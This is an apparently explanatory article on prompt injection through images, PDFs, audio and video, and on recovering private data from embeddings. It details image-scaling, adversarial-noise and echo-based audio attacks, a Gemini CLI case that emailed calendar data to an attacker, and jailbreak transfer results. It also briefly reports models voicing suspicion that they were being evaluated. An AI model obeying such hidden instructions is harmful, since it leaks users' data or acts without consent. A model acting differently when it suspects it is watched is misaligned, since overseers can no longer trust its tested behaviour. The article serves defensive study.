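A model can read the words in a picture without obeying them. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a small test in which researchers showed models a picture of a tiger and asked what it contained. Text in one version told the model not to describe the image, and text in a harder version told it not to describe the tiger. The researchers also asked what text the picture contained, to rule out misreading. Llava-72B, the best of the open models, read the text and obeyed the easier instruction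 but not the harder one. Larger models were more likely to obey, because they follow instructions better in general. A company that upgrades to a more capable model therefore can't assume the new model is safer, unless the developer has trained it to treat words in pictures as data.

Schneider (2026) points out in *Multimodal prompt injection* that a model could mistake a handwritten note or a watermark on a medical scan for an instruction, even if the writer was not an attacker. Similarly, if a garage writes "approved, pay in full" on a photo for its own files, an insurer's AI agent that reads the photo might treat the note as an instruction to pay.

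An operator can run software that extracts text from images and pass the extracted text through the filter for typed input. According to Schneider, OpenAI added such a detector after researchers got forbidden requests past its models by sending them as pictures of text. The researchers then cut the text into pieces and spread them over several tiles of one picture. The detector found nothing harmful in any single tile, but the model put the sentence back together.

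### Text that only the software reads

A model receives a picture as numbers, so it may detect text that people can't see. If every pixel of a white page has the value 255, lettering with the value 250 is invisible to almost everyone. The letters are still in the model's input, and a good encoder may pick them up. Schneider summarises a 2025 study in which Clusmann and colleagues put instructions that observers could not see into medical images. Across 594 attack samples, they misled every model they tested, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced both models several times.

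Transparent areas of an image can also hide instructions. vLLM fills these areas with white by default, so black text on them is visible to the model. An employee whose image viewer shows the same file on a black background cannot see that text.

PDF files make this even easier. A PDF contains instructions for drawing the page and often a layer of machine-readable text, which lets people search the document and screen readers read it aloud. The text layer does not have to match what the page shows.

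Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested what happens when a document's text layer differs from its visible page. He made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical when printed, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version had extra content in its text layer. Some of it addressed AI systems directly: a request to state their provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*. The layer also held an ordinary sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0. In fresh sessions, Howard gave each version to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

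Neither assistant produced the *Shining* line, attempted the signature or visibly answered the question about its identity. Both solved the sixth problem correctly (t = 3 or t = 8), and neither had added a sixth problem to the ordinary quiz. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the problem was in the text layer and not on the printed page. Codex wrote on its sheet that it treated embedded notes as content and not as instructions, but it still solved the problem.

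Four answer sheets, one per model and version, are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Howard could not see how either assistant opened the PDF. But the result does show a weakness in filters that search for commands, because the sixth problem contained no command and only added work that looked like part of the job. A garage could likewise put an invisible line for a new gearbox into the text layer of an estimate, and a model asked for the total might include it. A note like Claude's would alert a person who read the whole answer, but no one would read it if an agent passed the total straight to the payment system.

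The insurer could turn each PDF page into a picture and give the model only the picture. This removes the text layer, though pale lettering would still be in the picture.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

Image-scaling attacks hide an instruction in a large photo that the system shrinks before the model receives it. The photo looks ordinary at full size, and the instruction appears only in the smaller copy.

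To shrink a picture, software has to compute each new pixel from old ones. The crudest method, nearest neighbour, copies one old pixel and ignores those around it. If a system reduces a photo from 4,000 × 4,000 pixels to 1,000 × 1,000, it keeps every fourth pixel in every fourth row:

pixels kept = 1,000,000 / 16,000,000 = 1/16 = 6.25%

An attacker who knows which pixels survive can change only those and leave the other 93.75 percent alone. Take a dark corner of the photo where every pixel has the value 30, and raise the one surviving pixel in a 4 × 4 block to 200. An image viewer that averages each block to fit the photo on the screen displays

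(15 × 30 + 200) / 16 ≈ 41

which still looks dark. The model receives 200, a bright dot. Enough such dots form letters.

In general, if each side of an image shrinks by a factor of s, the attacker needs to control 1/s² of the pixels, so stronger shrinking leaves more room to hide instructions. A 3840 × 2160 photo shrinks by a factor of about 1.5 for Anthropic's newer models and 2.6 for the older ones. With nearest-neighbour scaling, an attacker would need to control about 45 percent of the pixels for the newer models and 14 percent for the older ones. Raising resolution limits therefore helps security here, although vendors did it for other reasons.

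Engineers call the underlying effect aliasing. Samples taken too far apart to capture a fine pattern form a different one, which is why a wagon wheel in a film can seem to turn backwards. In an ordinary photo, aliasing produces jagged edges and ripples. The attacker chooses the fine detail so that the ripples spell out a sentence.

Better methods compute each new pixel from several old ones, but often weight them very unequally. Bicubic interpolation, for example, uses a 4 × 4 block of old pixels. When the image library OpenCV uses it to shrink a picture exactly fourfold, the four central pixels of each block have a combined weight of about 1.4 and the twelve outer ones about −0.4, so an attacker can concentrate on changing the central four.

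The attack predates today's chatbots. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) published it in *Seeing is Not Believing*, and Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) analysed why it works and developed a defence in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. The attack exploits the resizing software, so it works regardless of which model receives the resized image. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the attack to scaling algorithms that do not treat all pixels equally, and names area scaling, which averages whole blocks of pixels, as a possible remedy. In the example above, area scaling would give the model 41, the same number the viewer saw. When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the defence, Konrad Rieck, one of its developers, knew of no real attacks.

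Those early attacks aimed at programs that sort images into categories. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, which the security company published in August 2025, applied the method to products that follow instructions. Its researchers succeeded against

- Gemini CLI, Google's assistant for the command line
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers
- Gemini's web interface
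- Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

They first had to learn how each product shrank its pictures. They sent test images with checkerboards, rings and slanted edges, and could usually identify the algorithm and the software library from the distortions in the results. Then they picked a photo with large dark areas and adjusted the pixels that the algorithm weighted most heavily, so that the reduced copy showed black text on red.

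In the most serious test, a user gave Gemini CLI a harmless-looking image. The user had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that links business applications. Zapier's default configuration included the setting trust=True, which approves every tool call without asking. Hidden text in the image told the model to use Zapier, and the user's Google Calendar data went to the attacker's email address. The command line showed no preview, so the user could not see the text. Vertex AI Studio did show a picture, but it was the full-size original.

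The theft needed two weaknesses. Resizing the image exposed the model to an instruction that the user could not see, and automatic approval let the model act on it without asking. A confirmation prompt would at least have shown the user an unexpected request to send calendar entries to a stranger. Trail of Bits recommends that systems limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, or else show users exactly what the model receives, including in command-line tools. It also recommends requiring explicit confirmation before text inside an image can trigger a sensitive tool call. It advises against looking for the safest resizing algorithm, because the attack is not limited to the three that its own tool covers.

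Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible but did not say how often it worked. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports success rates for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attack succeeded 84.5 percent of the time when software adjusted each picture according to the model's responses, and 32.1 percent of the time when the pictures were not adjusted.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, found much narrower limits for a related technique. They used an image generator to blend lettering into busy scenes such as woven fabric or foliage, so that the words emerge when the picture gets small, much as some posters make sense only from a distance. An image counted as a success if a model reported no hidden instruction at 512 × 512 pixels but did report it in the reduced copy. Averaged over four commercial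 models, the success rate fell steeply as the reduced copy got larger:

| Size of the reduced copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

Few systems would shrink a claim photo to 64 pixels a side unless they work from thumbnails. The prompt also told the models to list any text they could see, so the table measures whether they read the hidden text, not whether they followed the instructions in it. When the team put its images on web pages that AI agents had to operate, Gemini-3-Flash detected the hidden text in 68 percent of cases but took a harmful action in only 12 of 300 cases (4 percent), compared with 7 at baseline.

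Area scaling made almost no difference against these pictures. In a separate set of tests, 67 percent of attacks worked with it and 68 percent without. Area scaling defeats attacks that hide text in the few pixels that other scaling methods weight most heavily, but here the words are part of the large shapes in the scene, which remain after averaging. A detector that compared the text at full size with the text in nine reduced copies cut the success rate from 61 to 24 percent. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the attack against this detector, the detector still cut success from 42.5 to 15 percent. It rejected none of 70 clean images, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4 percent. The detector also needs ten model calls per image.

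### Noise computed from the model

The hardest method, adversarial perturbation, uses no lettering. It is a small computed change to an image or sound that changes how a model interprets it. A person notices only faint grain or nothing.

Pixels suit this kind of computation because their values can be changed in small steps. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel slightly would bring the model closer to the desired answer. A text prompt is harder to adjust this way because its words come from a fixed vocabulary, and nothing lies halfway between "door" and "invoice". If the gradient points to a spot between two words, the attacker has to try replacements one by one.

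Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the attacker's problem as

minimise over δ: L(F(X + δ; θ), Y_target), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here X is the original picture, δ the change, F the model with its parameters θ, and Y_target the output that the attacker wants. The loss L measures how far the model's output is from that target, and ε sets how much the picture may change. A common choice limits every pixel value separately, so that none moves by more than ε. The usual solution repeats one small step:

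δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

Each round moves every value by α in the direction that lowers the loss, then cuts back any total change that exceeds the limit. Typical settings are a limit of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, a step α of 1, and 300 rounds.

Such small changes are enough because a picture contains so many values. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to these values, and each value can change by at most ε, the best change lowers the loss by roughly ε · Σ|gᵢ|, because the very small reductions from each value add up.

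Li and colleagues list early demonstrations of such attacks. In 2023, Fu and colleagues showed that subtle changes to an image could get an agent to leak a conversation. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues built images that made models leak their context or ignore safety training. Computing such changes requires the model's parameters, which anyone can download for open models. The makers of most commercial models keep theirs secret, so the attacker has to compute the change on an open model and hope that it also works on the commercial one. Researchers call this transfer.

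### Does the noise work on a model the attacker cannot inspect?

A jailbreak gets a model to give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough attempt to find images that also jailbreak models they were not computed on, and mostly failed. Using more than 40 open models, they computed each image on one or more models at a time to make harmful answers to a whole list of questions more likely. The images always worked on the models they were computed on, usually within 500 optimization steps. They generally did not work on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. An image computed on eight models at once worked on all eight but no others.

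Attack images transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, four models started from identical components and differed only in some extra training data. An image computed on one raised the rate of harmful answers on the others from about 15 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 87.5 percent on the model it came from. When the image was computed on eight models closely related to the target, the attack reached nearly full strength. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transfer attacks are impossible. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Align is not Enough*, also found that jailbreak images weakened when transferred between open models, including between two sizes of the same model. They got better results by combining an image with computed text.

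*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite. The researchers changed the first picture in each of 1,000 pairs, within the 16-step limit, so that five open models encoded it much like the second. Then they asked commercial models to describe the altered picture. In August 2026 the description matched the second picture in 66.7 percent of cases on average over five recent models, from 55.7 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna to 81.2 percent for Gemini-3.7-Flash. Saving the pictures as JPEG files or filtering them reduced an earlier average of 85.5 percent to between 59 and 80 percent, depending on the filter. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows similar cases in the ordinary browser versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, where a panda was described as a dog and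 a pizza as elephants.

Both sets of results can be right because they measure different things. Jia and colleagues counted a false description as a success, which only requires misleading the vision encoder, and encoders trained on similar pictures probably represent them in similar ways. A jailbreak or hidden command has to steer the language model's output word by word, through a connector that differs between products. There is weaker evidence that these attacks transfer between models. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), jailbreak images computed on an open model worked in 17 percent of attempts on GPT-4o, 30 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35 percent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though these models were already old and the images used twice the pixel change that Jia's team allowed.

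Success also depends on the attacker's method. Schneider cites AnyAttack, a 2025 technique, as proof that perturbations transfer to commercial models. When Jia and colleagues tested it on six commercial models, it worked in 0.6 percent of cases, and another well-known method worked in 0.1 percent. Newer models may resist better, but not consistently. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5 series harder to fool than GPT-4.1, while in Jia's tests Gemini-3.7-Flash was slightly easier to fool than Gemini-3.5-Flash.

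The insurer should probably worry more about false descriptions than about commands hidden in noise. A claimant who wants money for an undamaged door only needs the model to describe the door as crushed, without the agent obeying any command.

### Recordings

A digital recording is also made of numbers, called samples. Speech models commonly take 16,000 samples per second, so a 15-second clip gives the attacker 240,000 values to adjust. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on 13 open models that process speech directly. In the scenario, the attacker controls only a recording, such as a meeting that someone wants summarised, and knows nothing about the user's request.

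Their method, AudioHijack, adjusts the recording so that the model begins its answer with the attacker's instruction. The model then continues as if the user had given it. The team solved three further problems:

- To make the attack work with unknown requests, they computed each recording against 100 different user instructions. Recordings computed against only one worked on 18 to 65 percent of new requests, and those computed against many on more than 77 percent.
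- To make the model favour the recording over the user's words, they added a penalty, max{κ − W, 0}, where W is the share of the model's attention that goes to the recording. The penalty disappears once W reaches the threshold κ.
- To hide the change, they shaped it as an echo, so that the result sounds like a recording from a slightly reverberant room.

On requests that were not used to develop the attack, average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 percent across six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing to help to misusing tools. In one test, a recording was used to make models look up the user's calendar and email it to the attacker. This worked in 95, 83 and 59 percent of trials on three models. Voxtral-Mini, the model with the lowest rate, often asked the user for confirmation before sending anything.

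SpeechGPT, the exception among the 13 models, fits the argument about words and numbers. It converts sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which leaves an attacker less to adjust than a larger vocabulary would, and at most 42 percent of attacks changed its behaviour as intended. Two other models that use more than 16,300 tokens were vulnerable like the rest.

The attacks again transferred best between related models. Recordings computed using open models from Microsoft and Mistral misled those companies' commercial voice agents in 52 to 98 percent of trials, depending on the attacker's goal. For a larger Mistral agent with the same sound encoder but a different language model, the range was 14 to 65 percent. Chen and colleagues say the attacks do not transfer well enough between model families, so a company whose supplier publishes no open version of its model has some protection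 for now.

The evidence that people would not notice the change is weaker than the title suggests. The team measured how noticeable it was with acoustic formulas and used no human listeners. It also compared each altered clip with a version of the original that already had an echo, so the echo did not count as distortion. Someone who knew the original recording might well hear a difference. The team also fed audio files directly to the models, whereas a caller's voice reaches the insurer through a phone network that compresses it.

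Warning the model about such attacks in its prompt barely helped. Asking it to check its own answer against the user's request caught only 28 percent of attacks. A detector that examined the model's attention caught 93 percent, but this fell to 69 percent when the attacker made the attack draw less of that attention, which lowered the attack's success rate by at most ten points. Such a detector also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service do not have.

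Some audio attacks give no instruction. Schneider describes a 0.64-second noise that makes Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, behave as if the recording had ended. When played before a call, the noise left the transcript empty more than 97 percent of the time. A call centre that keeps only transcripts would then have no record of what the caller said.

### Video

Researchers have studied attacks through video far less than attacks through images. Of 65 attack studies that Jain and colleagues tabulated, 58 involved images or video and 9 involved audio, but only 4 targeted video specifically. Schneider knew of no major public incident of prompt injection through video as of March 2026.

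Written instructions work in video roughly as they do in pictures. *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video* (2026) tested eight open models with harmful requests, either typed or written into the video. On one of them, LLaVA-Video-7B, requests written into the video succeeded about half the time, compared with about two-thirds of the time for typed requests.

Computed noise works less well in video. Models use only some of a video's frames and then condense them, which dilutes changes spread thinly over many pixels, according to *VidDoS* (2026). In *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) attacked the selection of frames instead. Some systems score each frame against the user's question and pass on only the best matches. The team altered harmful footage so that it scored badly and never reached the model.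 Re-encoding the video at a lower resolution when it arrived reduced the attack's success rate by 48 percentage points.

Frame selection can make people and models see different content in the same video, even without any computation. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a two-minute video from which a model receives 16 evenly spaced frames. The frames are eight seconds apart, so a four-second scene that every viewer notices can fall between two of them.

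The reverse should also be possible. If a system keeps one frame per second from a clip with 30, text on that frame would reach the model, while a viewer would see it for only a thirtieth of a second. This resembles the image-scaling attack, except that the system reduces the number of frames instead of the number of pixels. The attacker would need to control the one frame in 30 that the system keeps. Schneider describes instructions hidden in single frames, but as a scenario, not an experiment. The insurer could guard against this cheaply by saving the frames that the model received and showing them to the employee who checks the claim, which applies Trail of Bits' advice on previews to dashcam clips.

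## Are pictures and sound more dangerous carriers than text?

Hidden instructions can work in pictures and recordings, but it is a separate question whether the insurer should fear a garage's photo more than an email containing the same instruction. Some argue that it should, because a picture may slip past a text filter and reach a model that has had little training in refusing instructions in images. Developers have done most of their safety training on text. The survey *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (2024) states that many models obey words in an image when they would probably refuse the same request as typed text. In one of its examples, researchers added "Citizenship: United States" to a photo of a Japanese man, and the model disclosed personal details that it was supposed to protect for Japanese citizens.

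Some treat a picture as one more untrusted input. Anthropic, writing about agents that use a web browser, counts every webpage, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible carrier of malicious instructions, and gives equal weight to the many actions the agent can take. On this view, an insurer should worry less about how an instruction arrives than about whether the agent can approve a payment because of it.

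### The same instruction in both forms

Yeo and Choi (2025), in *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks*, asked eight models to summarise a website about Korean culture on which they had planted a request for instructions on making a shuriken, a throwing weapon. Only GPT-4o and Claude 3 accepted images. GPT-4o followed the request in every form. Claude 3 resisted it as text. When the request came in a picture, Claude 3 acknowledged it but did not give the instructions, which Yeo and Choi scored as a partial success. The study's evidence that pictures are more dangerous than text is therefore a partial success on one model. Their software also deleted common attack phrases from the website's text but not from the image, and they had to reconstruct some of the results because their logs were incomplete.

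A much larger test suggests the opposite. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) found that six models almost always followed a single instruction, whether it was typed or printed in an image. They then gave each model two conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image, such as to write about a cat and to write about a dog. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the typed instruction about twice as often as the one in the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often.

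The team also planted instructions in documents and gave them to ten models as ordinary text and as black-on-white pictures of that text. Across seven fixed attack wordings, pictures never succeeded more often than text. When pictures replaced text in documents supplied by the user, the attack success rate fell from 75 percent to zero for GPT-5.4 mini and from 98 to 55 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

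Testing a defence only against fixed wordings makes it look stronger than it is, because real attackers adapt. The team therefore ran two automated systems that searched for better attacks, separately for text and for images, and hired seven experts for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. The team tried every attack found on six models that acted as agents with banking tools, and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any attack worked.

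| Model | Success as text | Success as image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The percentages for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with 42 test cases, in which case the text and image results would differ by only one case on each model. On Flash Lite, nearly every attack worked as both text and image. The large gaps are on the three models in between. The experts may also have had more practice with text attacks, which would widen the gap.

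For sound, the team used a speech synthesiser to read the documents aloud and repeated the fixed attacks. The attack success rate fell from 27.3 to 1.3 percent on GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5 to 15.8 percent on Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Two models provide limited evidence, and reading a document aloud is a different attack from AudioHijack's computed echoes, which have no text equivalent for comparison.

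### Why text is usually stronger

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to how developers train models. Models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from typed examples, while pictures appear in training as things to describe. In Qwen3.5-9B, instruction training raised the success rate of text attacks from 2.4 to 69.0 percent, but raised the rate for image attacks only from zero to 4.8 percent. The team then trained three other models on harmless instructions printed in images, and the success rate of image attacks rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. So the gap may close as developers train models to operate screens, even if attackers get no better.

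This also helps to reconcile the result with the 2024 survey. Someone who puts a forbidden question in a picture needs the model not to refuse, whereas a garage that hides a command in an estimate needs the model to obey. Models have learned both refusing and obeying mainly from text, and they do both less reliably with pictures. Using a picture therefore helps the person with the forbidden question but hinders the garage, which is the greater threat to the insurer.

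Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, found limits to this protection. They gave six models 191 documents with a question about each, and planted one of three harmless commands: add a marker after the answer, put the answer in a set format, or replace it with "You are attacked!". The marker and format commands succeeded less often in pictures than in text on all six models. Their success rate fell below 12 percent on five models, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still obeyed about half of them. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, replaced its answer 78 percent of the time when the command came in a picture and 99 percent when it came as text. Larger lettering and a sharper page each raised that model's rate by more than 25 points.

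Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. In a separate test with eight wordings per document, Qwen's gap between text and image for the marker command shrank from 37 points to 3. Gemini's gap shrank similarly for the marker and format commands, but GPT-5-nano's did not. A claimant who can resubmit a photo several times may therefore regain much of the effectiveness lost by switching from text to pictures.

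The models often ignored commands in pictures even though they could read them. Gemini could transcribe more than 90 percent of the marker and format commands, but it followed only 38 percent of the marker commands and 58 percent of the format commands. Qwen followed 1 percent of the marker and format commands when given page images, 42 percent when given text-recognition transcripts of those images, and 71 percent when given the original text.

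If the insurer converts its scanned estimates to text and gives the model the transcript, it may turn a weak attack into a strong one. Text recognition is still useful for a filter, as long as only the filter receives the transcript.

### InkJect and forged alerts

The AI security company DeepKeep (2026) announced on 1 July that it had found a vulnerability it calls InkJect. An attacker puts a picture with barely visible instructions in a public code repository, and a developer asks a model to build something from that repository. In one test, the developer asked for a basic information page, and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials that gave the attacker full access.

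DeepKeep listed GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. Its technology chief, Yossi Altevet, said that by placing the instruction in an image, the team had manipulated models that would flag and refuse a text-based attack. DeepKeep also found that the models could read skewed lettering that defeated scanners based on text recognition.

DeepKeep sells an AI firewall and attack testing, so it benefits if customers believe their text filters are not enough. Its announcement reports only that success varied between models, without success rates, the number of attempts or figures for the text version. Its claim that images can get past text scanners is plausible, since cutting forbidden text into image tiles had already defeated an OpenAI detector. Its claim that models obey images containing commands they refuse as text is harder to generalise. Zhang, Baroian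 and colleagues found that the best text attacks on GPT-5.4 mini, the only model both they and DeepKeep name, succeeded far more often than the best image attacks. Both findings can be true, because a model that refuses a crude typed command may still obey a well-made picture.

Some pictures have no good typed equivalent. A forged system alert can persuade partly because it looks like a window from the operating system. In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) inserted forged alerts, document stamps and video overlays into 1,083 test cases and tried them on nine models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which have newer successors. On average, the attacks succeeded in 43 percent of web cases, 64 percent of desktop cases and 69 percent of video cases. Some of the original prompts told agents to handle dialogs on their own, but more neutral prompts lowered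 the overall average success rate only from 55 to 51 percent.

A desktop attack counted as a success if the model chose to click inside the fake button, and the team did not check whether the click would have done any harm. Every attack was visual, so the benchmark shows that agents reading screens are easy to mislead, but not that images mislead them more than typed text would.

### Rates for newer models

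Developers publish some injection success rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat describes the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. In a system with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt, or 57.1 percent with safeguards on. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of pictures. Agents that operate graphical interfaces commonly read screenshots, but the two settings also differ in what the agent can do and what else it reads.

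Anthropic reports that Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 in resisting injection during coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent (3/129). In a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. These rates are not broken down by text and pictures.

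The same is true of PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from another security vendor. It adds attacks to professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether an agent leaks data or changes systems without permission. Attacks succeeded 2.4 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3 percent against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6 percent against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 percent against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4 percent against Grok 4.5, which ranked last. The percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, or 5 successes against Carbon and 21 against Fable 5.2, and the margins of error for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra overlap. For a company choosing a supplier, the difference between models matters far more than the gap of two or three points between text and image attacks on Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

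Laboratory rates may also be too low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### What people hide in real documents

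Most known cases outside laboratories involve text. Search Engine Journal lists several: research papers with hidden orders to AI reviewers, "Summarize with AI" buttons that 31 companies used to try to plant mentions of themselves in assistants' memories, and a Connecticut court filing with instructions in three-point white type. It also describes a 2026 experiment at the University of Turin with 100 real papers, in which hidden instructions to review a paper favourably worked more than 98 percent of the time on both ChatGPT and Gemini.

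Search Engine Journal also claims in a heading that 1 percent of résumés contain hidden instructions, which overstates the original study's findings. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés held by the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 with hidden content. In more than 90 percent of those, the hidden content was only keywords, such as lists of skills, and applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, before screening with language models became common. The shares in the study's two datasets imply that about 140 résumés contained a hidden instruction, or roughly one in 1,400. In a validation test, 14 percent of the résumés the detector flagged were false positives.

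The detector looked only for hidden text that software could extract from a PDF. It would have missed a command inside an embedded picture, so the study does not show how common those are. Still, an applicant can add hidden text for free and without knowing how a model processes images, so most people have little reason to try anything harder.

The evidence on planted instructions supports treating pictures as one more untrusted channel, usually a weaker one than text. Pictures are the greater danger where a text filter is the main protection, or where an agent works from screenshots. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues propose turning untrusted text into images as a defence, but this doesn't protect against instructions in material that is already an image, such as the insurer's claim photos. Refusing photos would not make the insurer safe either, because a dishonest garage could type the same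 instruction into its email, and most of the models in these tests were more likely to follow it there.

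## Can private data be recovered from embeddings?

The insurer's search index keeps a file's embeddings after the model has read the file, so someone who steals the index can spend months trying to recover the original data. How much of a photo, an estimate or a phone call they could recover depends on what the embeddings were designed to preserve.

### How a photo and a sentence get similar numbers

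Most models that put pictures and text in one space learn from pictures with captions. CLIP learned from 400 million such pairs, according to Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for the caption. Each training step takes a batch of pairs, computes the similarity of every picture to every caption, and adjusts both networks. For a picture x with its own caption y, the training reduces

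loss = −log( exp(α · sim(x, y)) / Σₖ exp(α · sim(x, yₖ)) )

where the sum covers all captions in the batch and α sets how strongly differences count. The loss is small only if the picture scores far higher with its own caption than with the others.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example:

photo of a dented door: (0.8, 0.6, 0)

"dented door": (0.6, 0.8, 0)

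"cracked windscreen": (0, 0.6, 0.8)

Each list has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two lists is the sum of the products. The photo scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 with the first caption and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with the second. With α = 10 and only these two captions, the correct one makes up 99.8 percent of the sum inside the logarithm.

### Why companies thought the numbers were safe

Companies embed their files because keyword search cannot find a photo without a caption, and few employees remember the names of old files. Many rent the vector database from a specialist provider. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes an arrangement in which the customer sends the service only embeddings. The service returns the number of the matching document, and the customer retrieves the document from its own systems.

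Embeddings seemed private because nobody can read an accident report in 3,072 decimal numbers, and because compressing a text into a fixed-length list loses information. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, point out that an organisation might even keep only the embeddings to comply with a policy of storing less personal data.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

Embedding inversion turns the problem into a search for the text whose embedding comes closest to the stolen one. Morris and colleagues' method, Vec2Text, works like this:

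1. A model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings writes a first guess from the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model that the company used.
3. Software subtracts the guess's embedding from the stolen one.
4. A second trained model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference, and rewrites the text.
5. The attacker returns to step 2 with the new text.

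If the similarity is exactly 1, the attacker can be nearly certain the text is right, since two texts hardly ever share an embedding.

Exact recovery depends on the correction rounds. With GTR-base, an open embedding model, the first guess was never exactly right on passages of 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. Fifty rounds recovered 40.6 percent of the passages exactly, and 92 percent when the software pursued several candidate texts at once. For OpenAI's model of the time, the best figure was 60.9 percent, and it fell to 8 percent for passages of about 81 tokens. Companies often index longer passages than that, so a thief would probably recover most of the words but not the exact text.

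An attacker can recover private details from an embedding without reconstructing the text exactly. Morris and colleagues tested their method for reconstructing text from embeddings on hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted invented names. It recovered only 26 percent of the notes exactly but 89 percent of the full names.

Later results for commercial models vary widely. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), an attempt to reproduce the 2023 experiments, reported 94 percent on GTR-base but only 4.8 percent on the OpenAI model. Elaasar and Lopes retrained the attack for two newer models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The attack recovered 47.4 percent of health-related questions exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6 percent from Mistral's model. For general instructions, the figures were 24.5 and 18.5 percent. The health questions came from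 a public collection of chatbot prompts, where phrases like "What are the symptoms of" recur, so the result does not carry over to patient records. However, they used only five correction rounds and one candidate at a time, which probably understates what an attacker with more time could do.

### Attacks that need less

Vec2Text needs millions of texts embedded by the victim's model, but embedding them is cheap. In 2023, OpenAI's model could embed five million passages for about $35. Newer methods don't require the attacker to embed millions of texts.

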